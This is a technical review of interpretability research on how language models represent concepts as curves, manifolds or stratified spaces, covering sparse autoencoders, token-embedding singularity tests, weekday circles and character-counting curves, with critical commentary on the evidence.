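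A theorem in the paper gives conditions for capture. Let μ be the largest cosine between any two atoms, ignoring sign. If a group of k atoms spans the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

then an idealized decoder captures the manifold. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a torus in four dimensions. A million random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, with a largest cosine near 0.11, would satisfy both.

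The theorem considers only one manifold, but superposition puts many into the same activation. Twenty circles need 40 atoms, so the same condition would require the largest cosine between atoms to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. No dictionary of a million atoms could meet it, because the Welch bound for that size is 0.016. Such a dictionary might still capture the circles, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

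The idealized decoder also differs from a real SAE, which computes its coefficients in one pass and sets negative ones to zero. With non-negative coefficients, two atoms can represent only points in a wedge of the plane they span, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three atoms.

### Tests on synthetic data and on Llama

To test these ideas on data whose manifolds were known, the research team built 48 manifolds: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each one in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 atoms on sums of a few manifolds. Across runs, they varied the number of atoms that could fire at once from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they then measured how well a small group of atoms could reconstruct its contribution to the sum.

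The SAE captured manifolds best when about 4 atoms fired. With fewer, the atoms responded to unrelated manifolds and shattered them, and with many more, the SAE moved into dilution. Capture can't have been complete at the peak near 4, because the test data summed four manifolds at a time. These span about 2.6 dimensions each on average, so reconstructing all four completely would take around ten atoms.

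The benchmark also has enough dimensions to hold all 48 manifolds without overlap. If a line segment takes one dimension, the manifolds need 126 in total, and 128 are available. Their random subspaces do overlap, but this isn't superposition by the paper's own definition, which requires a total above 128.

The team trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B (d = 4,096), using 500 million tokens of text. They used templated prompts to examine concepts such as temperature, age, colour, year and day of the week. Reconstruction kept improving as they added atoms, and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the number of dimensions each manifold spans. They classify this as dilution. For the year concept, most of the SAEs learned some atoms that responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.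 *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind the research, describes atoms at the two ends of the temperature curve, one labelled as cold weather and the other as extreme heat.

These results are good evidence that current SAEs spread a concept over many atoms, but they do not show how many atoms each concept needs. In Llama, unlike in the benchmark, nobody knows which part of an activation belongs to the concept, so atoms for anything else that varies between the prompts could inflate the count. The SAEs also had at least 64 atoms firing at once, and in the benchmark, allowing many atoms to fire at once produced dilution.

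### Grouping atoms by when they fire

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, someone has to work out which atoms belong together. Comparing their directions may not help, since atoms that capture a circle can be perpendicular. The team instead recorded only which atoms fired, writing $s_i$ = 1 for an atom that fired and −1 for one that did not, and fitted an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

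$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Here p(s) is the probability of the firing pattern s, and $b_i$ accounts for how often atom i fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if atoms i and j tend to fire together once the other atoms are accounted for, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Within a group, capture should produce positive couplings, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. An algorithm then divides the atoms into groups with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

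In a very small test on nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often atoms fire together separated the concepts most clearly. The cosines between atoms did not separate them clearly. When the team applied the method to a whole SAE without labels, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, plus one they had not looked for, covering measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They describe this kind of grouping as an unreliable workaround until someone designs a tool to find manifolds directly.

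### Probing for one manifold at a time

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, takes a more direct approach for concepts that researchers can name in advance. His Manifold Probe starts from activations labelled with a concept's value z, such as a song's release date. It searches for a smooth function of z that a linear readout of the activation can predict as accurately as possible, then for another function uncorrelated with it, and so on. In a second stage, it finds the direction $u_j$ along which the activations vary with each function $g_j$. The estimated manifold is

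$$\phi(z) = g_1(z)u_1 + g_2(z)u_2 + \cdots$$

An ordinary linear probe would fix the function in advance, usually as z itself, and would miss any bends.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. At layer 16, he found a curve for time and a sheet for location. The most predictable function of time was close to the year itself, but the activations also linearly encoded several other functions of time. When he added points on the time curve to the activation at the end of a work's title, the model's answers about the work's release date shifted towards the chosen year. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had vanished by layer 20. He compared these runs with unsteered ones but not with steering along a straight line, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curve's bends matter.

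The method assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the activation. This assumption fails for release dates because, for example, a hip-hop album is unlikely to date from 1955. Some of the time curve could therefore reflect genre or medium.

### A curve or a family of discrete features

These measurements don't settle whether the model uses curves. Seven directions spaced evenly around a plane can be seven separate weekday features or seven points on a circle. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) develops the interpretation with separate features, in which groups of mutually exclusive features share a subspace perpendicular to those of other groups. Such features would also produce the negative Ising couplings seen in a shattered curve.

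Modell's results show how easily one description can be turned into the other. The data determine his functions only up to a rotation, so he could rotate the five leading functions of time without changing the curve or the points on it. He chose a rotation that made each function close to zero over most of the range, which turned them into features for separate decades. Rotating the functions for the location sheet in the same way produced features for many individual states.

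Some of the evidence for curved features does little to distinguish them from groups of discrete features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, different SAEs learned different atoms for a concept but agreed closely on its overall geometry. Any SAEs that reconstruct the same activations well should agree in this way, whether the underlying features are curved or discrete. The paper's steering experiments moved activations in straight steps between the averages of neighbouring groups of values. A smooth change from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" could mean that the activation was moving along a curve, or that one discrete feature was fading out as another faded in. Values that appear in a sensible order around a circle could also be discrete features, since Shi and colleagues report that correlated features in toy models can form cycles.

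Testing predictions about missing values would be more informative. Researchers could fit a temperature curve without prompts between 60 and 65 degrees, then check whether activations for those temperatures fall where the curve predicts, and whether moving an activation to a predicted position changes the model's answer to match. A list of separate features would not predict where these activations fall. Modell's test data do not provide this check because he held out individual works, not whole years.

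Another test is to increase the size of the SAE's dictionary. If the features are discrete, larger SAEs should stop dividing a concept once every category has its own atom, but if the concept lies along a curve, they could keep dividing it into shorter and shorter stretches.

State borders would also help distinguish a smooth map of the country from separate features for each state. Two neighbouring towns on opposite sides of a border should have nearly the same position on a smooth map, but separate state features would move their representations apart. A model could well use both, and its activations would then change gradually from town to town and jump at the border.

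## Token embeddings and spaces that are not manifolds

Sparse features would spread activations over many pieces of surface that meet along their edges, and their union is not a manifold. Researchers have looked for these meeting places most directly in the table of vocabulary embeddings, which is convenient because it is finite. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and a desktop computer can calculate the distance between every pair.

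### Singular points, strata and fibres

A point is *singular* if the set around it does not look like flat space at any magnification. For example, if a set consists of a horizontal plane and a vertical line through it, the point where they meet is singular. However closely you zoom in on that point, the set looks like a disc with a needle through it. Close enough to any other point, it looks like a flat disc or a short segment.

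The pierced plane is a stratified space, which means it is made of manifold pieces, called *strata*. The union of flat pieces that sparse features produce is also a stratified space, but the strata of the pierced plane have different dimensions and join at a single point.

A *fibre bundle* consists of a base with a copy of one shape, the fibre, attached at every point. The base of a long ribbon is a line, and its fibre is the short segment across it. In data, the base might be the signal and the fibre noise with the same number of dimensions everywhere. If the ribbon narrows to a thread halfway along, the fibre changes from a segment to a point, and the shape is no longer a fibre bundle.

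### A general test that needs too many points

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2016) give an algorithm that can in principle test whether a cloud of points lies near a manifold of chosen dimension k, with volume at most V and reach at least τ. It takes random samples and determines either that some manifold fits when the limits are loosened by a constant factor, or that none fits when they are tightened by a constant factor. The user chooses the probability of error in advance, and the number of samples does not depend on the ambient dimension.

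The number of samples needed depends heavily on the manifold's dimension k, because it grows at least as fast as V/τᵏ, where V is the manifold's volume and τ is its reach. If the data are scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, a reach of 0.1 and a dimension of 14 make 1/τᵏ equal to 10¹⁴. GPT-2 has only 50,257 token vectors, so a larger sample cannot be drawn.

The criterion is also an average, so it can miss rare defects. If one token in a thousand lay at a distance of 1 from a surface that contained all the others, the mean squared distance would be only 0.001.

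### Counting the tokens around each token

A method that needs less computation examines one token at a time. In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) count the tokens within distance r of a chosen token. If the tokens are evenly spread, the slope of log count against log r estimates the local dimension, much as the correlation dimension does for a whole set. A sudden change in slope as r grows suggests that the ball of radius r has reached a part of the set with a different dimension.

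For example, suppose the pierced plane has 100 points per unit of length on the line and 100 per unit of area on the plane, and a ball of radius r is centered on the line, 1 unit above the plane. The ball contains 100 points at r = 0.5 and 200 at r = 1, a slope of 1. Beyond r = 1 it also includes points on the plane, so the count rises faster, to about 1,340 at r = 2, a slope of 2.7. At r = 4 the count is about 5,510, and the slope has fallen to about 2.

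Robinson, Dey and Sweet estimated a median local dimension of 15.8 for the 1,694 GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit and 498 for the rest. They found bends in the curves for GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and concluded that all three vocabularies form stratified spaces.

They also estimated curvature from the same curves. On a curved surface, the log count has an extra term, −Ric·r²/(6(n + 2)), where Ric is the scalar curvature, a form of intrinsic curvature, so a curve that bends upwards gives a negative value. The median for tokens without digits was −63 in GPT-2, −169 in Llemma and −5,036 in Mistral. These values are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the embeddings. If Mistral's embeddings were 5.5 times smaller than Llemma's, that would be enough to explain the difference between the two. A denser patch of tokens nearby would also bend the curve upwards, even without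 any curvature.

### From visible bends to a statistical test

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, replaced visual inspection with a test. For each token:

1. They calculate the distances to all other tokens and plot log count against log radius.
2. They keep only radii below an estimate of the reach. On a surface with a smaller reach, a change of slope proves nothing. In the Swiss roll, for example, the count speeds up when the ball touches the next winding, although the sheet is smooth.
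3. They look for changes of slope at a smaller and a larger radius, and calculate a p-value for each, the probability of so large a change if the surface were regular.
4. If the slope changes at all, they reject a manifold. If it increases, they reject a fibre bundle as well. The threshold for both is a p-value of 0.001.

The ribbon shows why they treat an increase in slope differently. A small disc around a point in the middle lies entirely within the ribbon, so the slope is 2. A large disc extends past both edges, so the count grows only along the ribbon's length and the slope is 1. According to a theorem in the paper, the slope on a fibre bundle should only fall as the radius grows, but it rises for a point on the thread just beyond the end of the ribbon.

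The procedure took about 12 hours per model on an ordinary processor. In the table below, the dimensions are medians over tokens, and the fibre-bundle column is the total number of rejections at both radii.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle | Dimension, small radius | Dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
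| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

According to the conference poster by Robinson and colleagues, the medians exclude tokens for which the manifold hypothesis was rejected. Llemma's small-radius median and both quartiles equal its ambient dimension, 4,096. With a slope of 4,096, the number of neighbours within the radius doubles when the radius grows by 0.017%, so these tokens' neighbours are almost equally far away. The slope is therefore weak evidence about the shape of a surface.

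The choice of radius also explains an apparent conflict between the two papers. The 2024 median for Llemma's tokens without digits was 10.5, close to the later paper's larger-radius value of 11 and far from 4,096. GPT-2's 2024 median of 498 is closer to its small-radius value. A difference in estimated dimension between groups of tokens is therefore evidence of separate strata only if both estimates were made at comparable radii.

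### How much the rejections prove

Tests reject the manifold hypothesis for only about 0.1% of tokens, although Robinson and colleagues call the rejections frequent. A single true singularity would be enough to refute the global form of the hypothesis, but such a small share raises the question of whether the rejections are due to chance.

With a threshold of 0.001, about one token in a thousand would fail by chance even if every neighbourhood were regular. That is about 50 tokens in GPT-2, 32 each in Llemma and Mistral, and 50 in Pythia, close to the observed 68, 33, 40 and 54. Robinson and colleagues state that their smallest p-values account for multiple testing. If this correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance is not a plausible explanation. If it covers only the few tests at each token, a standard further correction, dividing a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tokens, would leave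 two rejections in GPT-2, three in Llemma and one each in Mistral and Pythia. A fibre bundle is also rejected at only one of those seven tokens, "Xan" in GPT-2.

Most of the rejections would not imply a singularity even if they were all genuine. A flat ribbon is a smooth surface with edges, but it fails the manifold test because its slope falls from 2 to 1. Of the 195 manifold rejections in the table, at most 23 involve a significant increase in slope, and none of those are in Pythia. The other 172 or more could come from shapes like this.

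Even an increase in slope is not conclusive evidence of a singularity, because the method counts tokens and does not measure area. Suppose the density of points on a flat plane jumps tenfold at a straight border. Around a point 1 unit from the border on the sparser side, doubling the radius from 1 to 2 multiplies the count by about 11. The slope rises from 2 at smaller radii to about 3.5, although the plane has no singularity.

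Embeddings may well be unevenly spread in this way. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors. They also tracked the embeddings of Pythia and SmolLM2 models through training and found that frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. The relation was weak or absent in a third family, EuroBERT. If a token's position depends on how often it occurs, an even density would be surprising.

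The choice of reach is a more basic limitation, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge it. They set the cutoff by inspecting the curves of a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the embeddings could still lie on a manifold with high curvature. In their poster's plot for the GPT-2 tokens "#", "$" and "¢", the radii run from about 3.6 to 4.0 while the counts run from 10 to 1,000. A change of slope at such a radius is evidence only against manifolds with a reach of about 4 or more. The test could not rule out a surface that bends on a scale of 1, and no other method could detect one with neighbours so far apart.

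The poster's claim is suitably narrow, ruling out only a "low curvature manifold" and a fibre bundle. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's title, but it is still important because only the version of the hypothesis with bounded curvature can be tested.

### Whether context removes a singularity

All of these measurements concern the input embedding table. But a model processes "monitor" in a sentence, which usually shows whether the word is a noun or a verb. It is therefore natural to expect the later activations to be more like a manifold than the embeddings are.

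Robinson and colleagues disagree and argue that singularities in the space of tokens lead to singularities in the space of token sequences. A sequence of w tokens corresponds to w vectors, so the space of sequences is a product of w copies of the token space. They support this argument with a lemma about products, but the lemma does not hold for all spaces.

The counterexample in *The Cartesian Product of a Certain Nonmanifold and a Line Is E4* (Bing, 1958) is a space that is not a manifold, but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The construction starts with a solid shaped like a doughnut with two holes, in ordinary three-dimensional space. This solid contains four smaller solids of the same kind, each of those contains four more, and so on forever. The points that belong to every stage form separate arcs, and shrinking each arc to a point produces the new space.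 It is called the dogbone space because one stage of the construction looks like a dog bone (Texas State University, *Bing’s Papers on Decomposition Spaces, 1957–1959*). Taking the product with a line adds a dimension, which leaves room to unlink handles that cannot be unlinked in three dimensions. *Cell-like closed-0-dimensional decompositions of R^3 are R^4 factors* (Edwards and Miller, 1976) proved that all the spaces mathematicians had modelled on the dogbone also give ordinary four-dimensional space when multiplied by a line.

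A singularity can therefore disappear in a product, but not if it comes from a change in dimension. In the product of two planes, each pierced by a line, a pair of points away from the intersections has a neighbourhood of dimension four if both points are on the planes, three if one is on a line, and two if both are on lines. With w copies, the dimension ranges from w to 2w. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so if the token space really consists of pieces with different dimensions, the space of sequences is not a manifold either, and showing this does not require a general lemma about products.

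The network could still remove the singularity afterwards. A layer that projected the pierced plane straight down would collapse the line to one point of the plane, leaving an ordinary plane. The poster's claim that longer contexts do not help rests on a theorem that addresses this possibility.

### The theorem and the generic transformer

Suppose the token space fits inside a manifold of dimension k. Then a sequence of w tokens has at most wk degrees of freedom. Collect the model's outputs at m positions, each a vector with d numbers. The theorem states that a *generic* transformer reproduces the space of sequences faithfully in those outputs, singularities included, if

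$$2wk < md \quad \text{and} \quad m \leq w$$

The factor of 2 arises because a typical smooth map can make a k-dimensional surface cross itself unless the target space has more than 2k dimensions. Similarly, two curves drawn at random on a sheet of paper often cross, but in three dimensions they almost always miss each other.

For Mistral 7B, Robinson and colleagues use a context of 4,096 tokens, vectors with 4,096 numbers and a k of 48. The condition becomes m > 96, so 97 of the 4,096 available output tokens are enough. Pythia needs 217. GPT-2 and Llemma don't meet the condition with the small-radius dimensions. GPT-2 would need 1,038 output tokens but has a context of 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193 but has a context of 4,096. All four models meet the condition with the larger-radius dimensions, but these don't reflect the finer spread of the tokens.

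The value of 48 underestimates k because it is a median. A manifold that contains all the tokens must have at least the largest local dimension among them, and a quarter of Mistral's tokens have an estimated dimension of 220 or more. With k = 220, the minimum rises to 441 output tokens. Since m cannot exceed w, the two conditions require k to be less than half of d. Mistral meets this requirement if no token has a local dimension of 2,048 or more.

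The theorem also concerns 97 outputs taken together. For a single output vector, the same inequality would hold only with contexts of up to 42 tokens. The theorem therefore does not show that one layer's activations at one token, which are what researchers usually study, contain a singularity.

"Generic" means that the transformers for which the conclusion fails are rare exceptions among all possible ones. But trained transformers are not a random sample. Training favors models that ignore differences between inputs that do not affect the next word, and this is the kind of merging that is exceptional under the theorem. The singularity could also be irrelevant even in a network that satisfies the theorem. If a layer shrank the vertical line to a thousandth of its length, the image would be singular in the strict sense but almost impossible to distinguish from a flat plane.

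### Do singular tokens make answers unstable?

Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts have the same meaning and one contains an irregular token, the answer to that one will probably be less stable. They also suggest that irregular tokens could explain why small changes in a prompt's format sometimes change the answer a great deal. They leave experiments on this for later.

The geometry alone does not support the prediction. A transformer is a continuous function on the whole activation space, and its sensitivity at a point depends on how steeply its output changes there, not on the shape of the set of possible inputs. A function that returned every input unchanged would be stable even at the singular point of the pierced plane. Training might make the function steep near irregular tokens. One could test this by replacing irregular tokens in many prompts with regular ones of similar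 meaning and frequency, and comparing how much the answers vary.

### Words with several meanings

If some of the singularities are real, one possible cause is polysemy, the property of having several meanings. Robinson and colleagues take this idea from a 2020 paper by Jakubowski and colleagues on word embeddings. Each word has only one vector in the table, so if verbs lie near one surface and nouns near another, the vector for "monitor", which can be either, ought to lie near both. Training could achieve this by making the surfaces touch there.

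The tokens for which the test rejects a fibre bundle include "monitor" and "affect", which can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder", a fragment of "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. The poster gives another case in Mistral's vocabulary, a cluster around the token "ember" where adverb endings such as "ly" seem to meet other word fragments at narrow points.

These examples are suggestive, but most common English words have more than one meaning. The same list also contains "Malaysian", "Palestinian", "Thankfully" and "nuance", which are hardly ambiguous. The explanation would need evidence that words with several meanings are more common among the rejected tokens than among tokens of similar frequency that passed.

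### A union of manifolds, or a manifold close up

A weaker hypothesis allows several manifolds with different dimensions. GPT-2's digit tokens fit it well. On the poster, digits, months, days of the week and compass directions are at the low end of the dimension estimates, and word fragments make up most of the high end. If these groups lie on manifolds that never touch, the vocabulary has no singular points, but it still isn't a manifold because its dimension varies.

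Robinson and colleagues (2024) suggest that this may be a critical difference between text and images, as images are commonly described as lying on a single low-dimensional manifold. But they didn't measure any images, and images could have the same structure. For example, pictures of hands can vary in more ways than pictures of doors, because a hand has many joints and a door has one hinge. A fair comparison, for images or text, would use the same number of samples from each class and the same range of distances, because both affect the estimated dimension.

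Bernas and colleagues accept that the vocabulary may not be a manifold globally, but reply that their work needs only a local assumption. They assume that in every sufficiently small neighbourhood of related meanings, the embeddings lie near a smooth manifold or a small union of manifolds. This is enough to define tangent directions, the directions along which a surface runs near a point, and they report that training gradients are unusually strong along them. But they do not test the assumption, and a flat cloud of embeddings that varies more in some directions than in others could also produce strong gradients along particular directions.

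The two versions of Bernas and colleagues' assumption differ at a singular point, such as the one where the line meets the pierced plane. No single manifold fits the shape around that point, however small the neighbourhood. A union of a plane and a line fits it perfectly, but the union has no single tangent plane there and its reach is zero, whereas their derivations require a positive reach.

"Sufficiently small" also has no clear meaning for a fixed vocabulary, because a small enough neighbourhood contains one token and any manifold can pass through one point. Hidden states are easier to test, since more text produces more activations and researchers can keep shrinking the neighbourhood to check whether a single smooth surface still fits.

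## Curves and surfaces that represent a single concept

A layer's activations reflect many features at once, so researchers looking for smooth curves usually vary one concept and average over everything else. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) do this for the days of the week. They insert each day into 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", record the activation at the day's name, and average the 20 activations for each day. They then fit a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. Researchers draw such a curve by projecting it onto the first two or three *principal components*, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most.

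### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekday circle without choosing the concept in advance. They grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components of these reconstructions. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group produced the days of the week in order around a circle, and another produced the months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first tracked how strongly the feature was present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

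A two-dimensional plot could also come from two unrelated features that happen to share a group. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for each breed of dog. They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 atoms by how far each group was from both cases. The groups for days, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

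To test whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 respectively. GPT-2 also has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic. It answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would.

For the two models that could do the task, the team fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle. They moved the day's point to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The plane of the circle therefore carries enough information about the day for this task. This doesn't prove that the model calculates by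 moving around the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite a later finding that models can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it.

### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines a concept with many more values, the number of characters in the current line of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, can continue text with a fixed line width, starting a new line when the next word would not fit. To do this, it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, because its input consists of tokens. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted line breaks at the correct positions with high probability by the third line.

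The team averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components account for 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, which trace a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. A large learned dictionary contained ten features that together cover the curve. Each feature responds to a range of counts, and the ranges get wider as the counts increase. Two features are active for most of the counts. Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone closely follow the curve, with slight kinks.

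A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). This shows only that some direction in the activation space tracks the count, and the representation could still be strongly curved. If the 150 counts were evenly spaced around half a circle, for example, a linear probe could project them onto the diameter and reach an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986.

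Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. The first deleted the leading principal components of the averages from the activations at one early layer. This increased the model's prediction error much more than deleting a random subspace of the same size, but only when the next token was a line break.

The other test used a sentence that had reached 42 characters on a 50-character line, leaving too little room for the next word, "aluminum". At three early layers, the team subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different count, and they made a matching change at the previous token. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the team edited the activations only within the six-dimensional subspace.

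### Why the curve ripples

Suppose a model has to store 150 possible values of a count as vectors. If the vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other, every pair is √2 apart, but the representation uses 150 dimensions. A straight line needs only one dimension, but its points must be far enough apart to be distinguishable despite noise, so the largest count would need a vector about 150 times as long as the smallest. Transformers also normalize activations between computations, which removes most differences in length.

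Rippling a curve moves neighbouring points further apart but uses more dimensions, as the closed curves used earlier to compare intrinsic and linear dimension show. With 150 points on a circle of radius 1, which uses two dimensions, neighbours are about 0.042 apart. A curve that combines three frequencies uses six dimensions and puts neighbours about 0.090 apart, without making any vector longer.

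The extra separation has a side effect. If two points on the three-frequency curve are an angle t apart, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\cos t + \cos 2t + \cos 3t}{3}$$

This falls to 0 at 45 degrees and to −0.44 at 75 degrees, then returns to 0 at 120 degrees. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* calls such rebounds *ringing* and reports them in the similarities between the character-count averages. It also reproduces ringing in a toy model, which starts with vectors that are similar to their near neighbours and perpendicular to the rest, then keeps only the five leading dimensions.

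The paper describes rippled curves as optimal, meaning that in the toy model they preserve the chosen pattern of similarities as well as five dimensions allow. The paper does not show that the same curve is best for predicting text.

### How attention compares two curves

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the current count with the line's width. It represents the width on a second curve, at the line-break tokens. An attention head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and each earlier activation by another, and the dot products of the results determine where it attends. Before this, count i is most similar to width i, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. In certain heads, the matrices rotate the curves so that count i aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

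The calculation is easiest to follow on a circle. Put count i at angle ai and width k at angle ak, for some constant a, then rotate the count by aε. The dot product becomes

$$\cos\big(a(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

which is highest when k − i = ε, so the head attends most strongly to the line break when ε characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width. If both numbers lay on a single line, the dot product would be proportional to ik and would just grow with the count, with no peak near the end of the line.

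A single head's output can be nearly the same for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different values of ε. Their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. Later layers represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't.

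The team used this account to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum sentence without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs the team tried had only a moderate effect.

### Circles from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the origin of these shapes by which words occur near each other. Their theory concerns word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such statistics. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is approximately

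$$M_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur together and $P_i$ is the overall probability of word i. Karkada and colleagues assume *translation symmetry*, which for the months means that $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart the two months are in the yearly cycle. January and March are then associated as strongly as June and August.

Write C(s) for the association between months s apart, and multiply the 12-by-12 matrix M by a vector whose entries are cos(2πkj/12). Setting j = i + s and expanding the cosine gives

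$$\sum_j M_{ij}\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{s=0}^{11} C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi k s}{12}$$

The sine terms cancel because C is the same forwards and backwards. The cosine is therefore an eigenvector of M, and so is the matching sine, with the same eigenvalue. These eigenvectors supply the coordinates of month j along the principal components:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\frac{4\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\frac{4\pi j}{12},\ \ldots\right)$$

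Subtracting the average month removes the constant term, k = 0, and k = 6 adds only one component rather than a pair. If the association between two months halves with each extra month of separation, the first pair of components forms a circle and accounts for 43% of the variance. The next pair goes around a circle twice a year and accounts for 22% of the variance.

Years do not form a cycle, so Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts an open curve with wave-like coordinates. The theory also explains why linear probes can read a year from a curved representation, because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. They found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in language model activations.

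When the team removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months, excluding "May", in the right order around a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal, which can restore the order of the months. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August".

Their theory also implies that if associations decay exponentially, as the measured ones roughly do, the path through all eleven dimensions turns by more than 90 degrees at every month. If the association halves with each month of separation, the turn is about 104 degrees, compared with 30 degrees in the plane of the circle, which is the smoothest part of the path.

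### What distance along a curve means

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask whether distances along a concept's curve match distances between its values. They scale the concept's representations to length 1 and make two assumptions:

- Each value z corresponds to exactly one point φ(z), and φ is continuous.
- For nearby values, the cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) is a smooth function g of the squared distance between z and z′, and it falls as that distance grows from zero.

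The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. For nearby values with distance D between them, the assumptions therefore give

$$|\varphi(z) - \varphi(z')|^2 \approx -2g'(0)\,D^2$$

Each small change in the concept's value moves the representation along the curve by a fixed multiple of that change, so the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the corresponding distance between values.

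Modell and colleagues linked nearby representations into a graph and measured the shortest routes through it. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text embedding model, the lengths of these routes had a correlation of 0.97 with distances around the calendar. The evidence for a similar match was weaker for colours around the colour wheel.

GPT-2's points for the years 1900 to 1999 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year) raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The formula is plausible because GPT-2 came out in 2019, but Modell and colleagues chose it after plain calendar years had failed. Choosing the formula afterwards weakens the test, because any smooth curve would pass if researchers could define the distance between two values as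 the length of the curve between them.

The stretching of recent years also conflicts with exact translation symmetry, which would separate every pair of consecutive years by the same distance. The exponential decay in Karkada and colleagues' theory conflicts with Modell and colleagues' second assumption, because it makes the squared distance between vectors grow in proportion to D, not D². As the values became more finely spaced, the length of the full curve would grow without limit. Keeping only a few principal components makes the curve smooth again, which may be why Modell and colleagues found that distances in the text embeddings matched only after projecting the data onto the first few components.

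### Comparing candidate shapes

*Supervised multidimensional scaling*, which Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tests several shapes on the same activations. A researcher chooses a candidate shape, such as a line, a circle or a set of equidistant clusters, and calculates the distance $d_{ij}$ that each pair of values would have on it. The method then looks for a linear map W from activations to three dimensions that reproduces these distances. It scores the result on activations that it did not use for fitting:

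$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(|Wx_i - Wx_j| - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

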